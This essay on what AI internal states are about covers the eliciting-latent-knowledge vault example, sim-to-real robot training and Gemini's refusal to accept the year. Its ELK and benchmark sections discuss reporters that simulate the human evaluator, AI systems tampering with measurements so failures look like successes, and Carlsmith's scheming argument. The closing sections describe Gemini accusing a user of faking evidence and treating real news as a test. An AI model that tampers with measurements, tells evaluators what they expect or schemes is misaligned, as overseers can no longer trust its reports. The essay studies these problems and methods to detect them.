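On a causal theory, the state carries information about both the diamond and the picture. If the diamond *D* affects the state *S* only by way of the picture *P*, information theory guarantees that

*I*(*S*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *P*),

where *I*(*S*; *D*) is the amount of information that *S* carries about *D*. So the state never carries more information about the diamond than about the picture. If a state were about whatever it carried most information about, this one would be about the picture, or about something even nearer, such as the electrical signal from the camera. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that purely informational theories generally put content at the wrong distance, and that they need functions to correct this.

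Functions don't automatically correct this, as Fred Dretske showed with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet can instead draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Even then, their magnets correctly indicate the local magnetic field, so they needn't be misrepresenting where the oxygen is. As with the frog's detector, evolution couldn't select for indicating low oxygen without also selecting for indicating the field.

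A second way of detecting oxygen wouldn't help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the bacteria also had light sensors, their inner state might have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*. Dretske therefore suggested that a creature must be able to learn any number of new routes to the same distant thing, so that the list of near causes is never complete. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it stops learning then. Similarly, if developers fix a network's weights after training, its list is complete when training ends.

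Peter Schulte's more recent proposal relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perception stable while the stimulation varies. For example, a plate still looks round when you see it from the side. The predictor's state would resemble this if it stayed active while the lights dimmed and the camera zoomed in, changing the picture but not the diamond. Garson objects that the core of the proposal is a restricted version of Dretske's and that Schulte doesn't argue for the restriction. Balthazar argues, based on how light stimulates the visual system, that constancy doesn't ensure that a perception is about a distant object either.

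Constancy rules out any single picture as the content, but not the long disjunction of all the pictures a camera might take of the diamond. As arrays of pixels, these pictures have little in common except that the diamond produced them, which is a fairly good reason to prefer the diamond as the content. That reason holds only if we already prefer natural contents to gerrymandered ones, and Garson considers Schulte's own naturalness condition ad hoc.

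### What training rewarded

On a teleosemantic theory, what the state represents depends on what affected the training signal. The predictor's loss compares its predicted footage with the footage the camera recorded. If the camera had recorded the same footage without a diamond present, every weight update would have been the same. This suggests that training selected the state for tracking the picture rather than the diamond.

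The training signal may affect what an AI's internal states are about. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. Developers could give it a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the report and 0 otherwise. If the wind gauge then jammed and always showed "no wind", the AI would keep earning its reward by answering "no wind". If the developers had instead checked its answers against observations from another station, a fully capable AI that learned of the fault would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the report's other measurements. This second AI's states are more plausibly about the wind, although the observations used to check its answers presumably came from a gauge too.

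Still, a follower of Ruth Millikan can argue that the diamond helps explain the predictor's success even when training checked only footage. Suppose the vault's lights go off every night and the camera records eight hours of black frames. To predict the first picture of the morning, the predictor has to retain some information from the evening. If it retains the "diamond safe" state, relying on that state worked in training because the diamond had stayed where it was.

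A structural theory supports the same answer, provided that the predictor exploits the match with the room. Researchers could test this by switching the state off during the black frames and checking whether the predicted morning picture shows an empty pedestal. Suppose the planned actions include turning the pedestal and moving it across the room overnight, and the predictor gets the morning picture right although no training footage contained anything like this. A model of where things are in the room would explain that success much better than a sceptic's suggestion that the predictor has only learned that evening pictures of a diamond usually come before morning pictures of one.

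Even so, the content might be less specific than *diamond*. If the vault had held a piece of glass that looked the same on camera throughout training, the weights would have been the same. The state could therefore be about *the bright stone on the pedestal*. Christiano and colleagues also allow that the predictor may have a separate state for what is at each point in the room, rather than a single state for the diamond. Someone would then have to compute "the diamond is in the vault" from many of these states.

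### Four situations

The diamond's owners would like to ask the predictor about it directly. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in hard ones.

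In the table below, a normal picture is one that shows the diamond on its pedestal.

| Diamond | Picture | Right answer if "safe" is about the diamond | Right answer if "safe" is about the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Normal | Safe | Safe |
| Present | Black, because the lights are off | Safe | Not safe |
| Absent | Empty pedestal | Not safe | Not safe |
| Absent | Normal | Not safe | Safe |

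If training contains only normal pictures of a diamond that is there and pictures of an empty pedestal, the two readings give the same answers, and more examples of those kinds wouldn't separate them. Separating them requires a black picture with the diamond present or a normal picture with the diamond absent, labeled according to whether the diamond is there.

Developers can easily include the black picture, since they can turn off the lights and still know where the diamond is. This rules out the reading on which "safe" means that the picture shows a diamond. It doesn't rule out a more sophisticated reading, on which "safe" means that a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude that the diamond is safe. A person who knew the lights were off would also conclude this. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that works this way a *human simulator*. They call the reporter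 they want a *direct translator*, because it puts the predictor's states into human terms.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in cases that mislead people, and people would label those cases wrongly. Suppose a training set of 1,000 questions includes ten in which the diamond is gone but the picture looks normal. People who go by the picture will label all ten "safe", so the direct translator will have ten answers marked wrong and the human simulator will have none. If the developers remove those ten questions, both reporters score perfectly, and the scores no longer distinguish the direct translator, which is the one the developers want. They could open the vault to check the ten answers, but then a reporter that predicts the result of that check would also score perfectly.

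The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. It considers two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both. The proposal targets the right difference, but developers can't measure how much a reporter's answers depend on the diamond by comparing them with the footage.

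Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, then every model that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then training that doesn't favour one fully capable model over another may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. The second theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model as well as at its answers.

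Neither theorem shows that a model lacks states about the diamond. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables, so in their setting the model already has a belief about the hidden fact. The connection between that belief and the model's answer may be faulty. A predictor could therefore have a state about the diamond while its reporter's word "safe" referred to what people would think.

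### Separating the readings in practice

The first experiments on this problem used small artificial worlds. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets on *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. In one dataset, each example is a short computer program. The "vault" is a list that starts with an item called a diamond. A protector and a robber act on the vault, and three measurements then check for the diamond. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements.

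The diamond dataset had 5,000 "trusted" training examples, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 "untrusted" ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements were positive and the diamond was there. In another 10%, all three were positive but the diamond was gone. The model never received labels that distinguished these two groups. Roger and colleagues left out such labels because producing them would require another measurement, and the researchers wanted methods that would work even if that measurement could also be wrong.

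Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. One was a probe trained to recognise examples whose measurements disagreed with one another, on the theory that fake successes would resemble them. It scored about 0.95 on the diamond programs and 0.86 on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target. On a dataset about whether computer functions were correct, no method beat the simplest baselines.

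The far cause in these experiments is only slightly removed from the measurements. The diamond is an item in a list, and in the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "truth" about whether the money was in the bank. A probe that succeeds on the stories has separated GPT-4's judgment about what an auditor would find from its judgment about what was really in the account.

Because the labelled data fit both readings, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, trained two classifiers to agree on the labelled examples but disagree on some unlabelled ones. Their method finds the unlabelled examples where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. On the diamond programs, it came within one percentage point of the 2023 probe, which scored 0.985 when Daniels and colleagues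 ran it themselves. On the stories, it easily beat the simple baselines, but the probe was still best, at 0.961. The new method used no measurements from the untrusted examples.

These are good results for detecting fake successes, but they show only that the model's activity contains enough information to tell the two situations apart. They don't establish what the model's states are about. The researchers also identified the classifier meant to track the truth by specifying that it should answer "no" wherever the two disagreed. Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may instead learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

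An approach closer to the structural theory is to examine why the model makes a prediction. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets the goal of distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will actually remain from a prediction that it will merely appear to. Roger and colleagues suggest that, in trusted examples, the model may predict that all the measurements will be positive because it has first computed that the diamond is there. In a fake success, it would reach the same prediction through a different computation, and researchers could look for that difference. They add that it isn't clear whether the idea is coherent without further assumptions about how the predictor works.

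*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of the evaluator during training and telling the model each time how good the evaluator is. After training, the model would answer as if for an ideal evaluator, whose answer about the diamond is true by definition. But the training examples come only from imperfect evaluators, and the model could extrapolate from them to an evaluator who is very good but still sometimes wrong.

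### Whether beliefs are only about observations

One participant in the discussion of the horse detector suggested that beliefs are only about observations. If so, there is no real choice between the diamond and the picture. On this view, believing that the diamond is safe means expecting certain footage, a certain reading if someone weighs the pedestal, and a certain sight if someone opens the vault. Even believing Pythagoras's theorem means expecting certain results when someone does calculations or folds paper.

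The view that the state is about "observations" fits the predictor's training well, since its loss depended only on footage. But it doesn't avoid the problem of near and far causes. The picture is a farther cause than the signal in the cable, and the signal is a farther cause than the numbers that enter the network. Someone who holds this view still has to say which of these they mean by "observations", and why.

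A common reply appeals to how people act. When you see a chair across the room, you must represent it as a solid object some distance away, because you wouldn't walk over and try to sit on something you represented as a pattern of light. This argument is convincing for people, who fall on the floor if there is no chair. It is less convincing for the predictor, which isn't penalized for a missing diamond as long as it predicts the footage correctly.

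Christiano and colleagues offer a better reply for the predictor. To predict what the camera will show after its picture has stopped matching the room, the predictor has to account for the mismatch. Some of its states must then vary with things that the footage doesn't show. Even if these states serve only to predict footage, they can still be about a diamond, just as a sailor's chart is about rocks although the sailor uses it only to stay afloat.

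The view has most trouble with two worlds that produce the same observations. Suppose the footage is identical in both worlds, but the diamond is missing from one. A belief about the footage is then equally correct in both. A defender can add later observations, such as what someone would see on opening the vault. But if the vault sinks to the bottom of the sea and nobody ever opens it, the belief that the diamond was inside is still true in one world and false in the other.

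## A robot trained in simulation and used in a real room

Many robots learn in a simulator, a program that calculates how objects would move, whereas the vault's predictor learned from footage of a real room. Engineers then copy the robot's trained network into a machine with motors and sensors. If the network has a state for how slippery the floor is, training shaped that state before the network had any connection to a real floor.

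### Training in many imperfect simulators

Engineers use simulators partly because a robot learning to walk often falls and breaks. In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries out actions, and training strengthens whatever led to higher rewards. This can take an enormous number of attempts. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience to control a five-fingered hand. The network gained 5 points for each completed move and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

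No simulator matches reality exactly. When the OpenAI team sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, the joints moved in visibly different ways. They adjusted the simulation to reduce the difference but couldn't remove it. A network that has adapted closely to one simulator may fail anywhere else.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, varying the simulator so much during training that the real world is likely to resemble one of the variations. OpenAI's training program began with a single setting, based on measurements of the real hand, and widened the range of each parameter whenever the network performed well at the edge of that range. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (on Earth it is about 9.8), and the cube was between 4.9 and 6.6 cm wide.

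Widening the ranges automatically made a large difference on an easier task, turning a plain block to a requested orientation up to 50 times in a row. A network trained on ranges picked by hand averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The best network trained on automatically widened ranges averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32 on the real hand.

Randomisation mattered even more for the separate network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without it, the network's error in the cube's orientation was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Two orientations picked at random differ by about 126 degrees on average, so the network did no better than guessing on real images. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

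### What the hand's memory contained

The network that moved the fingers had a memory, and during training it never received the cube's size or mass as an input. Akkaya and colleagues trained probes to predict from the memory alone whether a physical quantity was above or below its average. At the start of an attempt, the probes' accuracy was close to chance (50%). As the hand handled the cube, accuracy rose to over 80% for size but only to 50–60% for mass.

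They suggest that mass matters less for this task. The network that turned plain blocks stored more about mass, perhaps because it tossed the block around and had to control the force. Another probe predicted which of eight equal ranges contained the cube's size. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits, equivalent to guessing among eight ranges, to about 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four. The network seems to have stored only a rough estimate of the cube's size.

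The researchers wiped the network's memory in the middle of an attempt to see whether the network used it, and the next flip of the cube took longer. But wiping removes everything, so the delay doesn't show that the information about size made the difference. A better test would change only the part of the memory state that the probe uses to predict size and check whether the fingers open wider.

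All of these measurements come from simulated cubes. On the real hand, the best network completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 moves needed to solve a thoroughly scrambled cube, and completed all 43 in two of ten trials. Ordinary software worked out which moves to make, and sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned. The hand seemed more likely to drop the real cube early in a trial, and the team guessed that the network's memory hadn't yet captured how that cube behaved.

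### A walking robot on an oily floor

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, recorded a network's estimates while a robot was walking on a real floor. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and the robot was a 12-kilogram, four-legged machine without a camera. In the simulator, an encoder network μ compressed 17 hidden conditions *e*, including friction, load and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers *z*. A second network, π, chose each action *a* from the state of the robot's body *x*, its previous action and those eight numbers:

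*z*ₜ = μ(*e*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ).

A real robot can't look up the friction of the floor, so the team trained a third network to estimate *z* from the last half second of movements and commands. This is possible because the same command to a leg has different results on ice and on grass. The simulator supplied the true *z*, and training reduced the squared difference between it and the network's estimate. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this use of past observations and actions as a common way for world models to infer what they can't observe.

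The researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and had it walk across. It succeeded in 90% of runs. In the run they plotted, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the eight estimated numbers changed. The robot recovered roughly its old rhythm, but the two numbers stayed at their new levels while the floor was still slippery.

The robot also relied on the estimates. In simulated tests, switching off the estimating network cut the success rate from 73.5% to 52.1%. With the network off, the real robot stopped moving forward when it carried more than 8 kg.

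It is less clear that the estimates are about friction. Kumar and colleagues write that the estimates don't need to be correct in a "ground truth" sense, as long as they lead to the right action. Some different hidden conditions also have the same effects. In a simplified model, where acceleration is force divided by mass, a 12-kilogram robot whose motors have 90% of their normal strength accelerates exactly like a 13.3-kilogram robot with normal motors. If both conditions call for the same stride, the network can produce it without distinguishing them. The state that changed on the oil might therefore represent *ground that calls for this kind of stride*, which is still a claim about the ground and can be wrong.

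### A number in a program and a real floor

A simulated floor has a number attached to it, say 0.2, which the program uses to calculate how far a simulated foot slides, but the floor isn't actually slippery. On a strict reading of teleosemantics, training selected the robot's state for tracking that number. But no such number exists in the room with the oily sheet, so it is hard to see how the state could be right or wrong about the sheet.

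A simple causal theory has less trouble, because the oil caused the change in the estimate. It still has to explain why the state is about the oil rather than the joint readings, which are more direct causes. Dretske's version, which fixes a state's meaning during a learning period, gives the same answer as strict teleosemantics, since only the number varied during that period.

The theories also disagree about the camera network trained without randomisation. Its output seems to have carried almost no information about how the real cube was turned, so a theory that requires such information implies that the output wasn't about the real cube. On a theory based on function, the output was about the cube but wrong by 129 degrees, provided the network's function extended to real cubes. Engineers describe it the second way when they call the difference an error.

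On a structural theory, the scale of possible friction estimates matches a scale of floors from slippery to rough, and the match is equally good for simulated and real floors. The match with simulated floors explains why the network earned rewards in training. But the robot now stays upright on the oil because its estimates match real floors, which is some reason to say that they represent real floors while the robot is in use. This doesn't single out the floor the robot is on, since any floor with the same friction would fit the estimate equally well.

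### A function that covers any floor

A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the state's function was always to track the friction of whatever surface is under the robot. Similarly, a frog's detector can be about the fly in front of it, even though the flies that fed the frog's ancestors are all dead. Randomised training strengthens this reply because it rewarded the network for adjusting to the friction in each simulation. If friction had been 0.8 in every simulation, tracking it would have brought no extra reward.

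However, today's fly is the same kind of thing as the flies of the past, but a simulated floor isn't a floor, just as simulated rain isn't rain and doesn't make anything wet. If the state's function is to track friction, then it never performed that function during training, and it is hard to explain how training could have selected it for doing so.

The defender therefore needs a description that fits both the number and the oil. One candidate is *whatever makes commands to the legs have these results*, which is the number in the simulator and the oil in the room. This suits the walking robot well, because its estimating network receives only past commands and their results. The content is rather abstract, but it can still pick out something real, just as "whoever is at the door" refers to the postman if he is at the door, even if the speaker has never met him.

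Some of the selection also happened outside the simulator. OpenAI's engineers adjusted the simulated hand to match measurements of the real one. In an earlier project, they had repeatedly changed the randomisation after trying networks on the robot. If a range of settings had produced networks that kept dropping real blocks, they would presumably have replaced that range. Real blocks and a real hand therefore influenced which network the engineers kept, much as the wrongly booked trips influenced which travel agent the developers kept.

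This argument works less well for the walking robot, because Kumar and colleagues neither calibrated their simulator against the real robot nor trained the network further on it. But it would be strange if the robot's states were less about the floor because its designers had needed fewer corrections. Appealing to the general function is the better reply, since it doesn't depend on how many corrections were needed.

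### Learning during use

Another reply is that the network acquires a new function once it is in use. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, and Akkaya and colleagues describe their network as learning during use. In one simulated experiment, they disabled a random joint partway through an attempt. The hand failed much more often at first, then gradually less often over the following flips.

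The network's weights stayed fixed during these attempts, and only the contents of its memory changed. Whether this gives the states a new function depends on what the memory stored. If it retained a certain grip because that grip had worked, this is learning from feedback. But it may only have recorded that a finger wasn't moving, and the fixed weights then produced a suitable grip. That would be closer to noticing something than to learning a skill, because success wouldn't have selected the grip. The falling failure rate fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers could find two grips that work equally well with the disabled joint and see whether the hand keeps using the one that happened to succeed first.

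The reply doesn't apply to the walking robot. The robot's estimate depends only on the last half second, so nothing that worked two seconds ago can persist in it.

Even the hand would acquire new functions too late to explain its first errors. When an engineer first places a real cube in its palm, the network has had no feedback from real cubes. If it misjudges the cube's size and drops it at once, the appeal to new functions implies that it hasn't misrepresented anything, although the same misjudgment a minute later might count as a mistake. A general function explains why both are mistakes. Further training on the real hand would be different, because real successes and failures would then change the weights.

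### Models trained on images, language and action

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a system needs a body for grounding, but they see more promise in *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and instructions and produce movements. Examples include Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train such models on combinations of images, text, readings of the robot's body, recorded movements and task descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training preserves at least some internal states because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world.

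This depends on what earns the reward. If training only compares the model's movement with a recording of a person steering a robot arm, the model gets a perfect score by reproducing the recording, even if its own grip would have let the cup slip. Such a model is in much the same position as the imagined one that learns from recordings of people's lives. The simulated hand had the opposite problem, since it lost points for every drop although no real cube fell. Developers may throw out recordings of failed attempts, in which case success in the world does affect training, but only through their choice of recordings.

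Models of this kind now work in factories, at least on trial. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, though Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials. Another model tracked the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

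We can't tell from a success rate whether the robot has a state for, say, the weight of the bracket it is holding. Engineers could find out with a probe and an intervention, using brackets that look the same but differ in weight.

### Which floor the estimate is about

If a thermometer is calibrated in a bath of warm water and then hung in a kitchen, its reading is about the kitchen, because the kitchen's air moves the needle. Similarly, the walking robot's training supplied a range of possible estimates and a way of walking for each. Because the oily sheet then determined which estimate the robot had, that estimate was about the sheet.

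Suppose two robots with the same weights and training are on equally slippery floors, one in Leeds and one in Turin. Their estimates are the same, and the structure of their states fits both floors. Yet the Leeds robot's estimate is about the Leeds floor, because the Turin floor has no effect on it. A live causal link like this can tie a general model to the robot's room, but not alone, because it doesn't settle whether the state is about friction or about the joint readings. To settle that, we still need the training history or how the robot uses the state.

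The link can hold without the robot having any state that represents being in a real room. If someone connected the Leeds robot's network to a good enough simulator with the matching friction value, the network would go through the same states as it does in the real room. The link also covers only things that affect the robot's inputs. A slippery floor affects how the legs move within half a second, but the name of the town and today's date have no effect.

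## A chatbot that would not accept the date

On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released its language model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it and told it the year was 2025. The model insisted it was still 2024.

In a post on X quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He showed it news articles, images and, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), screenshots of Google searches. The model replied that he had made them with generative AI, and it listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries.

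Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for "gaslighting" him. It also explained that its pre-training data had ended in 2024. That was nearly right. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the model's *cut-off*, the date its training data end, as January 2025. But the explanation is weak evidence about what caused the error, because the model could have composed it from general knowledge about language models.

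### Real news taken for fiction

The previous version had made the same mistake. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, describes how the model, while helping a user with a script, called dates in 2025 "far in the future" in its reasoning and blamed the user's clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

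Searching the web didn't always help. In February 2026, a user read the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro produced before its answers. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model found the right name but wrote in its reasoning that the news reports looked like satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it concluded that its search results were simulated and that someone was testing how it handled invented futures. The prompt gave the correct date, which the model treated as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

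Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a milder case from December 2025. Gemini was reading another model's comments on its code, and its reasoning included the possibility that the user was testing it.

Reports about later use describe milder problems than dismissing real news as fiction. The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026) said in August that Gemini often gives outdated answers because Google's software decides for each question whether the model gets its search tool. Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, which Tabbit reproduces, include the line "Remember it is 2026 this year". Google presumably added this because the model didn't always use the date it received.

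### Knowing everything except the time

A professor knows that the department meeting starts at noon and wants to be on time. At noon he is still sitting in his office. Then he realises that it is noon *now*, and he gets up. The philosopher John Perry used this example in 1979, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, to argue that no general fact can take the place of a belief about what time it is now. The professor already believed that the meeting started at noon, and he got up because he formed a new belief about the current time.

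David Lewis made the point more strongly in the same year, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. He imagined two gods who know every general fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

Lewis concluded that a belief places the believer somewhere within a world. We can write a possible position as ⟨*w*, *x*, *t*⟩, where *w* is a world, *x* is someone in it and *t* is a time. A belief is then the set of positions that the believer thinks could be their own. Whether a position is in the set depends only on *w* for a general belief, such as the belief that 2025 follows 2024, but it also depends on *t* for the belief that it is now 2025. A system therefore cannot work out *t* from facts about *w* alone, however many it learns.

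David Kaplan explained in *Demonstratives* how the word "now" can refer to a time that the speaker can't identify. He distinguished a word's *character*, a rule for finding its reference, from its *content*, which here is the time it refers to. For any context of use *c*, the rule is

character("now")(*c*) = the time of *c*.

Someone who wakes from a coma in 2025 and says "it is 2024 now" has said something false about 2025. They don't need any information about 2025 to refer to it.

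It isn't always obvious which context determines what a word like "now" refers to. If I record "I'm not here now" on an answering machine on Monday and you ring on Tuesday, "now" seems to mean Tuesday. Gemini had learned from text written before February 2025, but it wrote its replies in November, in answer to questions about that day, so November seems the right context for its words. A parrot could also say "it is 2024 now", though, so Kaplan's rule doesn't show that anything inside the model was about the present.

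Joe Carlsmith applied a related distinction to AI in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a paper on whether a model might behave well in training to gain power later. He divides situational awareness into general information about the world, such as how developers train models, and *self-locating* information about the model's own situation, such as which laboratory is training it and when. He considers it very plausible that advanced systems will have the first kind and somewhat less clear that they will have the second.

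Perry's argument shows that the second kind has two parts. Someone could know that Gemini 3 Pro's training data end in January 2025 without being Gemini 3 Pro. The model needs both that fact and the belief that the fact is about itself. With both, it could have ruled out 2024, because nobody can run a model before its training data exist.

### A stopped clock and a photograph of a clock

The obvious reading of Karpathy's conversation is that Gemini had a false belief about the actual present. However, language models learn to continue all kinds of text, including stories, so Gemini may have treated the conversation as a scene in which an assistant in 2024 meets a man who pretends to come from the future. On this reading, its belief about the date was correct for the imagined scene.

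A system can be wrong about the present only if it has a state that is about the present. A clock that stopped at ten past three is wrong at noon, but a photograph of that clock isn't, although the hands point the same way. Neither responds to the actual time, but the clock is for telling the current time. A system with no state about the present would be ignorant of the date but not mistaken. So if Gemini really was mistaken, it represented its own time.

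On a causal theory, it is hard to say what the model got wrong. Text from 2024 and earlier caused the model's state, so the state may be about that period, and right about it. Karpathy's articles did connect the model to November 2025, but until the search, they didn't change its answer about the year.

On a teleosemantic theory, whether the chatbot's model represents the present depends on whether training ever rewarded tracking it. Pre-training probably didn't. Predicting the next word of a 2019 blog post requires information about when the author wrote it, not today's date. Fine-tuning might reward tracking the present, since people who ask for the date want the real one. But if all the ratings came from the same few months, always giving the same year would have earned the same reward, just as a robot earns no extra reward for tracking friction that never varies. Developers could vary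 the date in training and state it in each prompt, though this might reward tracking the date in the prompt rather than the actual date. A defender of the theory can reply that the chatbot's answer has the function of telling users the date, and that "2024" failed to do so.

A structural theory would start with the model's timeline. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model's past ends. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", varying the year, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They define the *associative current year* as the first year for which the past tense is less likely. In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, it was on average within 0.85 years of the training cut-off.

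One of these models, OLMo2-7B, used this part of its timeline. When the researchers replaced its activity along a single direction for one year with its activity for another, the tense of the next verb changed to match. But the timeline fits the world as it was at the training cut-off. Counting which verb tenses accompany which years in the training text puts the boundary between past and future in roughly the same place. The timeline's structure alone gives us no reason to call that boundary misplaced in 2025.

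van Adrichem and colleagues also asked models directly what year it was. The models learned their answer to this question mainly in fine-tuning, and it was easy to change. A date in the prompt changed the stated year to the intended one in 94.6% of trials across 351 different years, but it did the same for the associative year in only 1.7%. A model can therefore give the right date while its verb tenses still fit an older one. These were fairly small open models, and Gemini may work differently, but the result makes it risky to assume that a model has one state that is its belief about the date.

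I think the false-belief reading fits Gemini better, mainly because of the user with the script. Nobody had set up a scene about time travel, yet the wrong year affected how the model interpreted the dates on that user's machine. The February transcripts also support this reading, because the model needed some idea of what was real to classify the news of 2026 as fiction. But this could also have been part of a story about an assistant that suspects a test. The model's actions would be better evidence. If a model with calendar access books "next Tuesday" in the wrong year, with no story in the prompt, the wrong year is affecting what it does in the world.

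### Three possible causes

The training cut-off is the simplest explanation. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so a model whose data end in January 2025 was trained on little text about 2025. It may also misstate its own cut-off. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models sometimes give a cut-off that is too early while inventing events from well after their training.

But an old cut-off doesn't explain why the model rejected the evidence. Someone returning from a year in Antarctica also has old information, but expects to have missed some news. A second possible cause is that the model had no input about the present, or none it had reason to trust. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that it did not know the date, but used the correct one once the developer's instructions included it. In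 Karpathy's case, the only evidence came from the person the model suspected of tricking it.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the year being 2025. It estimates that it would be certain to see convincing articles if the year were 2025, and that a trickster would have a 90% chance of producing each one. Ten articles multiply the odds in favour of 2025 by (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9, which raises the probability only to 2.8%. If the model then does its own search, and estimates that a trickster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of faking the result, the probability rises to about 97%. But if it suspects that the search tool is also part of a test, the search will hardly change the probability, which would fit the February transcripts.

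The third possible cause is training in which the model's situation was likely to be a test. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro partly by reinforcement learning, which often uses artificial tasks. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the model's reasoning in contradictory or impossible situations during training. In one case it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". In a safety test whose prompt gave the date as 22 November 2024, the model correctly suggested that an odd timestamp might be a "simulation artifact". If many training tasks had old dates and invented web pages, doubting news from 2025 would often have been correct during training too. This explanation is a guess, because the report describes only a few such transcripts.

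Training a model to resist false claims could have a similar effect. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. This is usually helpful, but true news from after the cut-off can also contradict the training data.

Experiments could separate these causes. If the cut-off is the cause, models trained identically except for a later cut-off should get the year wrong by correspondingly less. If missing input is the cause, a date in the prompt and a working search tool should end the disbelief, as search did for Karpathy but not in February. To test the third explanation, researchers could show the model the same articles before and after reinforcement learning. They could also show it surprising but true reports from before the cut-off that its training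 data lacked. If it called those fake too, the year wouldn't be the main problem.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It searched for dates that, when included in the prompt, made models do worse on ordinary test questions. Only Meta's Llama 3 models had statistically significant losses in accuracy, at dates such as 1941 and 3846. They mostly refused to answer, often questioning the date. Their prompts also stated a cut-off of December 2023. Moving that stated cut-off back, so that 1941 and 1963 came after it, removed most of one model's losses. Moving it forward to the year 3000 also removed 40–61% of them, so the order of the two dates doesn't fully explain the losses. Four other kinds of model also had a stated cut-off in their prompts but didn't refuse like this. A date that conflicts with the cut-off is therefore not enough to cause disbelief, and differences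 in training probably matter.

### Honest mistakes and alignment

If alignment means that a system is trying to do what people want, a wrong date looks like a different kind of fault from misalignment. Gemini was trying to give Karpathy a true answer, and switching on a tool fixed the problem.

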